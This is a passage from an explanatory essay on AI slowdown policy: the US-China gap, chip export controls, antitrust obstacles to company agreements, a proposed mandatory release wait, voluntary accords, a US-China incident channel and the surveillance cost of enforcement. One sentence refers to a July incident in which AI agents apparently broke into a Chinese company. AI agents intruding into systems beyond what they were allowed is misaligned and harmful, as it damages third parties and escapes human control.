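Forecasts of how far Chinese AI developers will trail American ones differ widely. Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best public model by early 2027, and the head of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai replied that it wouldn't take that long. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese developers might fall as much as nine months behind. Since then the American government has made it much harder for them to rent advanced chips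 abroad. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled ones another fifth. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has said it will train its models more slowly.

Even a large lead might not reassure American officials. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She thinks the fear is as much psychological as technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for putting off regulation. Similarly, Cold War leaders whose country was ahead still worried about what their rival might be hiding.

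ChinaTalk's estimate is a good argument against the claim that America cannot slow down at all, but it supports Lifland's case much less. A lead of a year or so might allow the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, if Chinese companies slowed as well, but a slowdown of many years would need an agreement with China.

### Agreements with rivals

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves first, but he warns that some useful forms of cooperation are "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. A promise among AI companies to train smaller models or release them later could look like such an agreement, even if its purpose were safety. Common safety standards carry less legal risk, and the government can protect some agreements. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president sponsor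 voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

A law that made every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days would avoid the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It would also remove the disadvantage OpenAI complains of. The company said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

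The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it cannot be enforced in court, and he vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord could still make slowing down easier later, if the auditors learn enough to tell whether a company is keeping a promise.

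Four days before the accord, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese call them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel is a modest start, but it would have been useful in July if the agents had broken into a Chinese company.

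Some Chinese experts distrust the American debate over slowing AI. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report based on the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say both sides aim to hold China back. State media have their own reasons to say this, but Amodei's proposals make it easy to believe. He wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls and making the democracies' lead "as large as possible". In an essay on the competition up to 2028, Anthropic says America's main task is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint over the hydrogen bomb for a trick, and Chinese leaders could see an AI slowdown the same way if it came with tighter chip controls.

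An agreement might have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips in monitored data centres. The American government could then use its chip controls as leverage, but only if it were willing to relax them.

### The price of checking

People who distrust governments more than AI object to a halt because somebody would have to enforce it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that global control of computing would require intrusive surveillance and a dangerous concentration of power. The monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty supports his concern.

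Amodei's proposals would need much less surveillance. Evaluators would work inside a handful of companies that have already agreed to admit them, and most people would never notice. But a waiting rule can only slow companies that governments know about. If better methods let small groups train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor much more widely, and the objection to surveillance would be stronger.

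Some of the equipment for a wider search is already in use. On the day Amodei and Altman published their statements, Nvidia announced that it had begun tracking the location of its chips to prevent smuggling into China. The same technology could help inspectors verify a treaty or help a government track its own citizens' computers. How it is used will depend on the laws that govern who may see the data.
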